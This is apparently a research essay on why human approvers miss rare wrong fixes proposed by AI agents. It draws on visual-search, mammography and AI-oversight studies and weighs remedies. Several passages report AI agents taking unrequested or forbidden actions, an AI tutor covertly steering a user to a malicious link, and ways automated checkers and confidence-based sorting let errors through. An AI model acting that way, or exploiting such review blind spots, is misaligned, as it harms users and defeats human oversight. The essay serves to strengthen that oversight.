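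The 9% estimate is too optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the wrong fixes are obvious and each approver misses 10% of those, while the other half are subtle and each approver misses 50%. Each approver's overall miss rate is still 30%, but together they miss 1% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones, or 13% overall. If neither approver can open anything that describes the new storage format, both will miss the problem.

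People miss hard-to-see targets more consistently than clear ones, as the third section explained. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes a test in which 22 people searched every display twice. They made a miss both times in 4.8% of displays with two clear Ts, about what chance would produce, and in 17.8% of displays where one of the two Ts was faint. Two different people might share fewer misses than one person searching twice, but a faint letter would be hard for both of them to see.

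Two approvers would probably miss the same errors more often than two image searchers, because both read the same persuasive summary by the same agent. The second approver may also see that the first has approved. A company could reduce these shared misses by hiding the first decision and giving the second approver the release notes instead of the agent's summary. These are inferences, based on the fact that a second reviewer helps most when the two can miss errors for different reasons.

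### Do pairs find more in practice?

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues had pairs of people search luggage images for rare weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the pairs did no better than the stronger searcher in each pair, because when one person missed a weapon, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues describe the result as a small reduction in misses. Both descriptions can be right, since the stronger of two searchers misses fewer weapons than the average searcher.

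Kunar and colleagues found a much clearer benefit. They asked 48 people without medical training to look for cancer in mammograms. Cancer appeared in 2% of the images in a set of 1,000 and in 50% of the images in a set of 80. Each person searched alone in one session and with a partner in another. Half of the pairs sat at one screen and agreed on each answer. The others worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted a cancer as found if either person reported it. People could correct an answer while the next image was on the screen.

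At 2% prevalence, working with a partner at a shared screen cut the final miss rate from 7.5% to 2.5%, and working with a partner in a separate room cut it from 6.5% to zero. False alarms stayed at around 1%, with no measurable rise. People answered about as fast with a partner as alone, so a pair used twice the working time, or roughly two extra hours to find about one more cancer out of 20.

These pairs may have done so much better than the earlier ones because, as Kunar and colleagues point out, the earlier experiment didn't separate hasty keypresses from real failures to see the weapon. Their data suggest that this distinction matters when two people share a keyboard. On first answers alone, pairs at one screen missed 15.8% of cancers and people working alone missed 15.7%, so the pairs would have shown no benefit without the chance to correct themselves. In separate rooms, where each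 person pressed their own keys, the miss rate fell from 12.1% to 2.9% even on first answers.

The cancers were also easy to recognize, which makes two people less likely to miss the same one. In a second experiment, people looked for eight different masses, four of them cancers. When the cancers were rare, individuals missed 17% of them and pairs in separate rooms missed about 6%. The second person still prevented most of the misses, but pairs missed about twice the 3% expected if their mistakes were independent.

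This experiment also tested having two people view the images in opposite orders, so that they don't both tire on the same ones. Pairs with opposite orders missed 4.2% of the rare cancers, and pairs with the same order missed 7.5%. With six pairs in each group, that difference could easily be chance. An earlier randomized trial with radiologists found no effect of order on how many cancers they detected.

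Clinical results are mixed, partly because clinics rarely learn what both readers missed. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, Posso and colleagues analyzed data on 28,636 women in a Spanish screening program. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, for miss rates of about 5% and 12%. Double reading also led the program to recall 44 more women for tests. Each additional cancer took about 2,600 more readings, and Kunar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that double reading wasn't cost-effective there. Independent second readers would have cut the miss rate to 1.5% if either reader could trigger a recall. The program instead sent disagreements to consensus or arbitration, which can dismiss a cancer that one reader found.

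A second approver is hardest to arrange when the service is down. If a colleague needs five minutes to reach a computer at night, the wait uses more than a third of a quarter's allowed downtime at 99.99% availability. It would make more sense to require a second approver only for fixes that could do lasting damage. If those are a tenth of all proposals, the extra reviewing time falls from 33 hours to about three per 1,000 proposals, and low-risk fixes, such as a restart that turns out not to help, don't have to wait for a second approver.

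Two approvers could also divide the work. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites research by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them. One approver could check only whether the fix threatens stored data while the other checks whether it addresses the fault. Only one person would then look for each kind of error, so the 9% calculation would no longer apply.

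### Paying people to find rare targets

Paying reviewers to catch wrong fixes has the same effect as raising the penalty for a miss in the fifth section's formula for β. A reviewer who responded optimally to the reward would miss fewer wrong fixes but raise more false alarms.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran four online experiments, each with 36 people, who searched for three possible targets under a time limit. Each display contained at most one target. When the rarer targets earned more points, people missed fewer of them and found them faster than when every target earned the same. This reduced the low-prevalence effect but didn't eliminate it, and rarity influenced people more than reward did.

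The points only earned entries in a lottery for £25, so a larger prize might have done more. The experiments also varied how often each target appeared among displays that contained one, whereas nearly all the cases an approver sees contain no error. In earlier studies, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that a higher reward could restore the detection of rare targets, but two other teams (Won and Leber; Clark and Gilchrist) got contradictory results.

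Rewards would be hard to use with approvers even if they worked. A bonus for catching a real error would come less than once a year in the first section's example, too rarely to teach anyone much. The company would also have to penalize false alarms, which mostly stay hidden, or an engineer could collect the bonus by rejecting anything doubtful. Rewards for catching planted errors would come more often and be easier to score, if the planted set also included correct fixes. Appealing to people's sense of responsibility costs less, and it had some success in the motivation experiments by Kunar and colleagues in the previous section, though the groups were small.

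### Choosing people who already search well

Employers could also select good searchers instead of trying to improve everyone. People differ widely in how many rare targets they find. In a study by Schwark and colleagues, 3 of 40 people found none and 8 found all of them.

Peltier and Becker (2017) looked for ways to predict who would do well at low-prevalence search. They had 141 students search for a T among similar Ls at 10% and 50% prevalence. The students also took tests of visual working memory, vigilance and control of attention, and filled in a short personality questionnaire. Those three abilities, introversion and performance at 50% prevalence together accounted for more than half of the variation in performance at 10%. The better searchers found more targets without raising more false alarms.

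Most of that predictive power came from the search task itself. Performance at the two prevalence levels correlated at 0.67, which alone accounts for about 45% of the variation. The three ability tests had correlations of only 0.28 or 0.29, or about 8% each, and the correlation for introversion was weaker still. An employer would therefore learn most from a short trial of the actual job with plenty of targets, and could skip the personality questionnaire.

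People who performed better at 10% prevalence also tended to take longer to answer "absent", with a correlation of 0.79. The enforced delays show why it doesn't follow that everyone should take longer. Someone waiting for a timer may not use the time to search, whereas someone who chooses to keep looking presumably does.

An equivalent trial for approvers might use something like 50 simulated proposals, 25 of them wrong, and take about 100 minutes. If an approver's true miss rate were 30%, their score would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who approves nearly everything, but not to rank the members of a team. Nobody knows whether such a score would predict how many rare errors an approver catches months later. Knowledge of the service probably matters more than general search ability, as programming skill seemed to in *Looks Fine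 to Me*. If a team of eight allowed only its best four to approve fixes, those four would have twice as many nights on call.

### Asking for the most suspicious item

Taylor and colleagues changed the search question in three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, reported in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. Instead of saying whether a target was present, participants picked the item in every display that looked most like a target. The low-prevalence effect shrank greatly, and participants needed no training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says this method eliminated the effect completely, and adds that people frequently picked the target when one was present.

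The instruction probably works because it removes the "absent" answer. Searchers can't give up with nothing to report, and they don't have to decide how much evidence is enough. But they also flag an item in every display, so an airport that used the instruction would have to open every bag.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step. People first picked the item most similar to the target, then decided whether it was a target. Becker and colleagues report in their article on probe trials that the low-prevalence effect returned in the second decision, so finding the best candidate evidently doesn't stop people from dismissing it.

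The equivalent for an approver would be an instruction to name the most likely way the fix could fail, and it would probably have the same problem. The engineer might type "version 41 might not be able to read the new orders", assume the agent must have allowed for this, and approve the rollback. The instruction could still help an engineer who would otherwise have approved without thinking about the database, but it wouldn't help one whose criterion for rejecting a fix is too strict.

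Naming a risk might do more if a test, rather than the approver's judgment, settled the doubt. In the order-service example, a script could copy one order from after 01:30 and test whether version 41 can open it. If naming and testing a risk took a minute per proposal, 1,000 proposals would take about 17 hours, half the time a second reviewer would need. The tests could catch at most the ten wrong fixes among them, and a sound fix that passes would be delayed by only a minute.

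Another difference from the laboratory is that an approver has to think of the possible failure, whereas the most suspicious item in an image is already there to find. After a month of correct fixes, an approver might write "may not work" every time. A menu of specific failures would make it harder to give such a generic answer, but it would also make people less likely to think of failures that weren't on the menu.

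### Showing what an action would do

The remedies so far try to change the reviewer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, changed the approval screen instead. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. As in the order-service rollback, nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

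Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
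| The same facts, organized around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the effect in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. It didn't show whether this broke the user's rule.

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first screen and the last, while each decision took about 17 seconds longer. Most of the fall came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around their effect reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so this benefit is uncertain. When violations depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the new screen.

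People became better informed and somewhat more suspicious. Based on the pooled rates, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last screen, while the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. The gain in sensitivity is encouraging because most of the other remedies mainly make people more willing to object.

Half of the requests were unsafe, so the experiment can't show whether a better screen reduces the low-prevalence effect. If only 1% were unsafe and people still rejected unsafe and legitimate requests at the same rates, those using the last screen would catch about three more unsafe requests per 1,000 reviewed than those using the short description, and would also reject about 58 more legitimate ones. But people would probably become less suspicious as unsafe requests became rarer, which would reduce those false alarms and bring back some of the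 misses.

In the other experiment on agents, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action individually. Others made some decisions in advance by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money.

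The rules increased misses. People who wrote them let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points more than people who approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they then approved most of the actions they should have stopped. They saw 11 requests on average instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing rules is included. Because 39% of actions were out of bounds, this experiment doesn't test the effect of rarity either. It suggests that a standing rule protects an approver only if it makes the decision in advance. For example, "never roll back past a change in how orders are stored" would stop the rollback at 02:10, but "ask before rolling back" would just send the request to the approver, as already happens.

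### How the remedies compare

The last column of this table is inferred for every remedy, because nobody has tested any of them during a real outage. "Not known" means the studies described above don't settle the matter.

| Remedy | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms | Does it fit an outage in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced delay | None in difficult searches | Not known | Poorly. Every fix waits, including the correct ones |
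| Splitting the display, or showing unsearched areas | None | Not known | It adds little delay, but there is no benefit to gain |
| Second reviewer, either can reject | Fell from 6.5% to zero in an easy search, probably less in hard ones | No clear rise in the experiment, but could nearly double | Only for fixes that could do lasting damage |
| Third person settles disagreements | 30% would fall to 22% if mistakes were independent | Would nearly disappear | Poorly. It may mean waking two more people |
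| Larger rewards for rare targets | Fell, but rare targets were still harder to find | Likely to rise unless they carry a penalty | Yes, but real catches are too rare to reward often |
| Choosing good searchers | Lower among people who score well | No higher | Yes, if the team is large enough to choose from |
| Picking the most suspicious item | The low-prevalence effect disappeared | Every case without a target produces one | Only if a quick test can settle the doubt |
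| Picking an item, then answering yes or no | The low-prevalence effect returned | Not known | It is quick, but it may change few decisions |
| Showing the combined effect of an action | Fell from 55% to 24% at 50% prevalence | Rose from 8% to 14% | Yes. It added about 17 seconds |
| Standing rules that mostly say "ask" | Rose by 20 percentage points at 39% prevalence | No large change | Only rules that say "never" would help |

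## Do reviewers miss less when software sorts or flags cases first?

Sorting proposals before people see them should lower the share of wrong fixes that reviewers miss, but any wrong fix that the software clears may go through unread. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI that sorted and marked mammograms found a larger share of cancers. In laboratory studies, though, people were more likely to miss a cancer that the software hadn't flagged. None of this research separates the effect of higher prevalence from the effect of accurate software.

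### What sorting gains and loses

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 fixes and ten are wrong. A checking program lets 900 of them run without review and sends the other 100, including eight of the wrong ones, to an engineer. The prevalence of wrong fixes in the engineer's queue rises from 1% to 8%, but the other two wrong fixes run unreviewed.

The curve from the 2005 baggage experiment, which is only an illustration for approvers, gives a miss rate of 30% at 1% prevalence and about 17% at 8%. Without sorting, the engineer would read all 1,000 proposals and approve three of the ten wrong fixes. With sorting, the engineer would read only the 100 flagged proposals and approve about 1.4 of the eight wrong fixes among them. The other two wrong fixes would run unread, bringing the total to 3.4. The engineer would therefore miss a smaller share of the wrong fixes they read, but slightly more would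 get through overall. Review would take about 3 hours instead of 33, at two minutes per proposal, and 898 correct fixes would run without delay or any risk of the engineer wrongly rejecting them.

Let s be the share of wrong fixes that the program sends to the engineer, m₀ the engineer's miss rate without sorting, and m₁ the miss rate with it. Sorting reduces escapes only if

s(1 − m₁) > 1 − m₀

With the miss rates above, the program has to send on about 85% of the wrong fixes. If it sends on fewer than 70%, even an engineer who missed nothing in the shorter queue couldn't make up for the ones the program held back.

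A team can also keep reviewing the cleared fixes. In the next table, engineers miss 17% of wrong fixes among the 100 doubtful proposals and 39% among the 900 cleared ones, where about 0.2% are wrong. When two engineers review a fix, either can stop it, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who reviews the 1,000 proposals | Total reviews | Wrong fixes approved |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer reviews all of them, with no checking program | 1,000 | 3.0 |
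| One engineer reviews the 100 doubtful ones only | 100 | 3.4 |
| Two engineers review the 100 doubtful ones only | 200 | 2.2 |
| One engineer reviews all of them, with the doubtful ones flagged | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Two engineers review the doubtful ones, and one reviews the rest | 1,100 | 1.0 |
| Two engineers review all of them, with no checking program | 2,000 | 0.9 |

Having a second reviewer check only the doubtful proposals is nearly as safe as having one check every proposal, and it takes 45% fewer reviews. But if engineers approved all the cleared proposals without reading them, 2.2 wrong fixes would get through instead of 1.0.

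The 17% may also be too optimistic. The program sends the engineer the proposals it can't clear, so the correct ones among them probably look more suspicious than average and are harder to tell from the wrong ones. Sorting also doesn't give engineers more practice. At 20 proposals a week, 1,000 proposals take about a year, and the engineer would see eight wrong fixes in that time instead of ten. Sorting might help an engineer who expects every proposal to be fine, but not one who has forgotten what a wrong fix looks like.

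### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks parts of a medical image that may contain disease. A person still reads every image, but a marked image is more likely to contain a cancer than an unmarked one. Studies in clinics have found little benefit from CAD, as Kunar (2022) explains in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. One problem is that developers usually test it on sets of images in which cancer is common.

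People also rely too much on the software's marks. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* that correct marks helped people find rare cancers. But when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing, people missed more cancers than they did without it. The paper also cites experiments by Drew and colleagues in which wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common.

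In Kunar's own experiments, students without medical training searched 1,000 mammograms at a time, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of those 100 images, the simulated software marked the cancer in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images, so about 26% of marked images and 3% of unmarked ones contained a cancer. Students missed the largest share of cancers in the unmarked images.

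Students missed 21% of cancers when they judged each image before seeing any marks, compared with 29% when the marks appeared with the image. False alarms didn't clearly change. The improvement came from images with a mark in the wrong place. When the marks were correct, students who judged the image first did slightly worse (11% missed, compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. The order made no clear difference for unmarked cancers.

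Students who could choose whether to see the marks missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared, but they raised fewer false alarms. They chose to see the marks for only 34% of images.

Software can have this effect without marking the image itself. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 volunteers across four experiments saw a written message beside each mammogram flagged as suspicious. This message appeared beside 20 of 30 cancers and 90 of 270 healthy images. The remaining images had no message in two experiments and a message such as "Cancer Absent" in the other two.

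Overall, volunteers missed more of the cancers that the software hadn't flagged, and the gap was wider when every image carried a verdict. In one experiment the gap was reversed, which the researchers couldn't explain. An unflagged image had the same 5% chance of containing a cancer in all four experiments, so the wider gap can't be just a sensible response to the odds. Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the software displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest.

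By analogy, a green "checks passed" label on every cleared fix could make approvers less careful than no label at all. Asking approvers for a first opinion before they see the checker's verdict might help when the checker warns about the wrong thing, but probably not when it overlooks a problem. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Patterson and Kunar also report that people rely less on CAD when researchers describe it as more fallible. All of this is inferred from untrained volunteers searching images.

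### The Swedish screening trial

The best clinical evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which tested a modern AI system in ordinary breast screening. Its final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

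| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. By this measure, screening missed 19.5% of cancers with AI and 26.2% without it. In earlier results from the trial, summarized in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

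The miss rate improved mostly because screening found more cancers, rather than because fewer appeared later. The published rates imply about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years, and some might never have caused harm. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial does show that the AI-supported method didn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers set in advance.

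That is a good result for a method that nearly halved the reading, but we can't tell how much of it came from higher prevalence. The AI both changed which mammograms got a second reader and marked suspicious areas, so a radiologist might have found a cancer because cancers were more common in the queue or because a mark showed where to look.

The CAD experiments by Kunar and by Patterson and Kunar don't isolate the effect of prevalence either, because prevalence stayed at 10% throughout while the accuracy of the software's advice varied from image to image. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, described in the second section, came closer. It showed radiologists the same cancers at two prevalence levels, one in the clinic and one in the laboratory, but the two settings also differed in other ways.

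Researchers could test approvers by showing one group only the 100 doubtful proposals and another group the same 100 mixed with the 900 cleared ones, all without labels. Both groups would judge the same eight wrong fixes, so any difference in misses would come from prevalence or from fatigue in the longer session.

### When people get the cases that an AI is unsure of

A checking program must decide which cases are doubtful, and an AI's own confidence is an obvious way to do so. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, an older model, on questions that ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI assistants. The AI alone answered 68.9% correctly. Sending people the questions it was unsure of raised accuracy to 69.3% at best, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

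The AI's errors were indeed more common among the questions sorted as lowest-confidence. It was wrong on 62% of those questions, compared with 31% of all the questions in the test. People also found them harder. Individuals working without help answered 28.4% of the low-confidence questions correctly, compared with 43.5% of all the questions. This supports the concern that an engineer's queue of doubtful fixes would be unusually difficult.

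The researchers then showed 46 people the AI's two most likely answers to each low-confidence question, with explanations. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 24.6% with its answers and 19.3% without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

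So people often accept an AI's errors even when errors make up most of what they see. These participants were online workers rather than experts, and engineers who know a service well might do better. But a company shouldn't assume that approvers will catch wrong fixes just because wrong fixes are common in their queue.

Confidence was also useless for some kinds of question. When the model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, its confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A program that sorted fixes by confidence would clear any wrong fix with a high confidence score.

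In another condition, the AI split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the task into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A checking program could fail an approver in the same way. It might check whether the errors began after the release of version 42, but not whether version 41 can read the new orders.

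### Errors that pass both systems

The agent that proposes a fix and the program that checks it may miss the same problem. If both rely on the alert, the logs and a list of recent releases, and the new storage format appears in none of these, both could conclude that the rollback is safe. Using a different AI model for the check wouldn't help if it had the same information.

Shared blind spots can also make a checker look better in tests than it is in use. Suppose it catches 95% of wrong fixes when the evidence is in the logs, but only 10% when the evidence is in data that neither system uses. A test that included only the first kind of error would put its catch rate at 95%. If the agent's real errors were split evenly between the two kinds, the checker would flag only about half of them, well below the 85% needed in the example above, and clear the rest.

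Software that flags cases is probably worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error. The judge scored the notes against a transcript of the consultation. Depending on the version, it gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when the error was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%.

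Fox and colleagues think the judges struggled because an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the instructions or combining several judgments barely helped. Having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note worked better. The version that found the most omissions caught only 36.9% of them and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes.

If a checking program did equally well on fixes that leave out a necessary step, and ten of 1,000 proposals had that fault, it would send about 65 proposals to the engineer, including four of the faulty ones, and clear the other six. One engineer who reviewed all 1,000 and missed 30% of the faulty ones would let three through. But people might miss more than 30% of omissions. In the study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of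 the omissions.

Past errors can help direct reviewers to cases where the evidence itself is missing. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on food-assistance payments in the United States. The simulation assumes that AI can flag a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly, but not income that the applicant never reported. In the combined method, staff check the AI's flags first, then cases without flags, starting with those that look riskiest based on past errors.

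In the simulation, review based on risk alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method. That ratio depends on assumed rates, such as the AI flagging 80% of the errors visible in the file. The same idea could work for approvers without a statistical model. If past rollbacks failed because of changes to stored data, a company could have a person review every rollback to a version from before such a change, whatever the checker concluded.

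### Automatic checks in operations

Google combines automatic checks with a rule that sends risky actions to people. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, any system that an agent can act on must support a dry run, which predicts what an action would do without carrying it out. The company's control program, Actus, also assesses each action under current conditions. Draining a site might be safe on a normal afternoon but dangerous at peak regional traffic, so one of the checks is whether there is enough capacity elsewhere.

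These checks should work well when software can measure what makes a fix wrong, as it can with capacity. They may help less with the order-service rollback. A dry run could correctly predict that version 41 would replace version 42 on every machine without revealing that version 41 can't read recent orders. The dry run would catch that problem only if it included the test suggested in the previous section, opening a recent order with version 41. That test would also avoid the shared blind spot, because its result wouldn't depend on either AI system's assessment of the release.

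Google's rule for risky actions sorts actions by whether they could do harm, not by whether they are likely to be the wrong fix. Draining a site at peak traffic is risky even when it is the correct fix. Wrong fixes could therefore remain rare in the approver's queue, and the low-prevalence effect could be as strong as before. The rule still makes sense because it directs people's time to the decisions where a miss would do the most damage. Approvers might also do better if the request included the reason the action was risky, since they would have something specific to check.

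If Actus wrongly rates an action as low-risk, no person reviews it before it runs. Google limits the damage by having Actus check afterwards whether the fix worked and by letting engineers pause every agent's actions at once. These safeguards work well against a bad drain, which engineers can reverse, but they help less if a rollback has already made orders unreadable.

Google also wants the AI that writes code to be separate from the AI that tests or reviews it, so that the reviewer doesn't inherit the writer's assumptions. That should reduce shared reasoning errors, but it won't help when both systems lack the same fact.

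Google's published results are about speed rather than safety. In controlled comparisons, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to stop the harm by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many wrong fixes the automatic checks stopped, sent to a person or let through, and no other operations team appears to have published such figures.

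A company could start by recording how often engineers later have to undo a fix that the checks cleared. Reviewing a sample of cleared fixes would take much longer. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of cleared fixes are wrong, engineers would have to review about 1,500 without finding an error. That would take 50 hours at two minutes each, and errors would be even rarer in the sample than in the fixes approvers review now.
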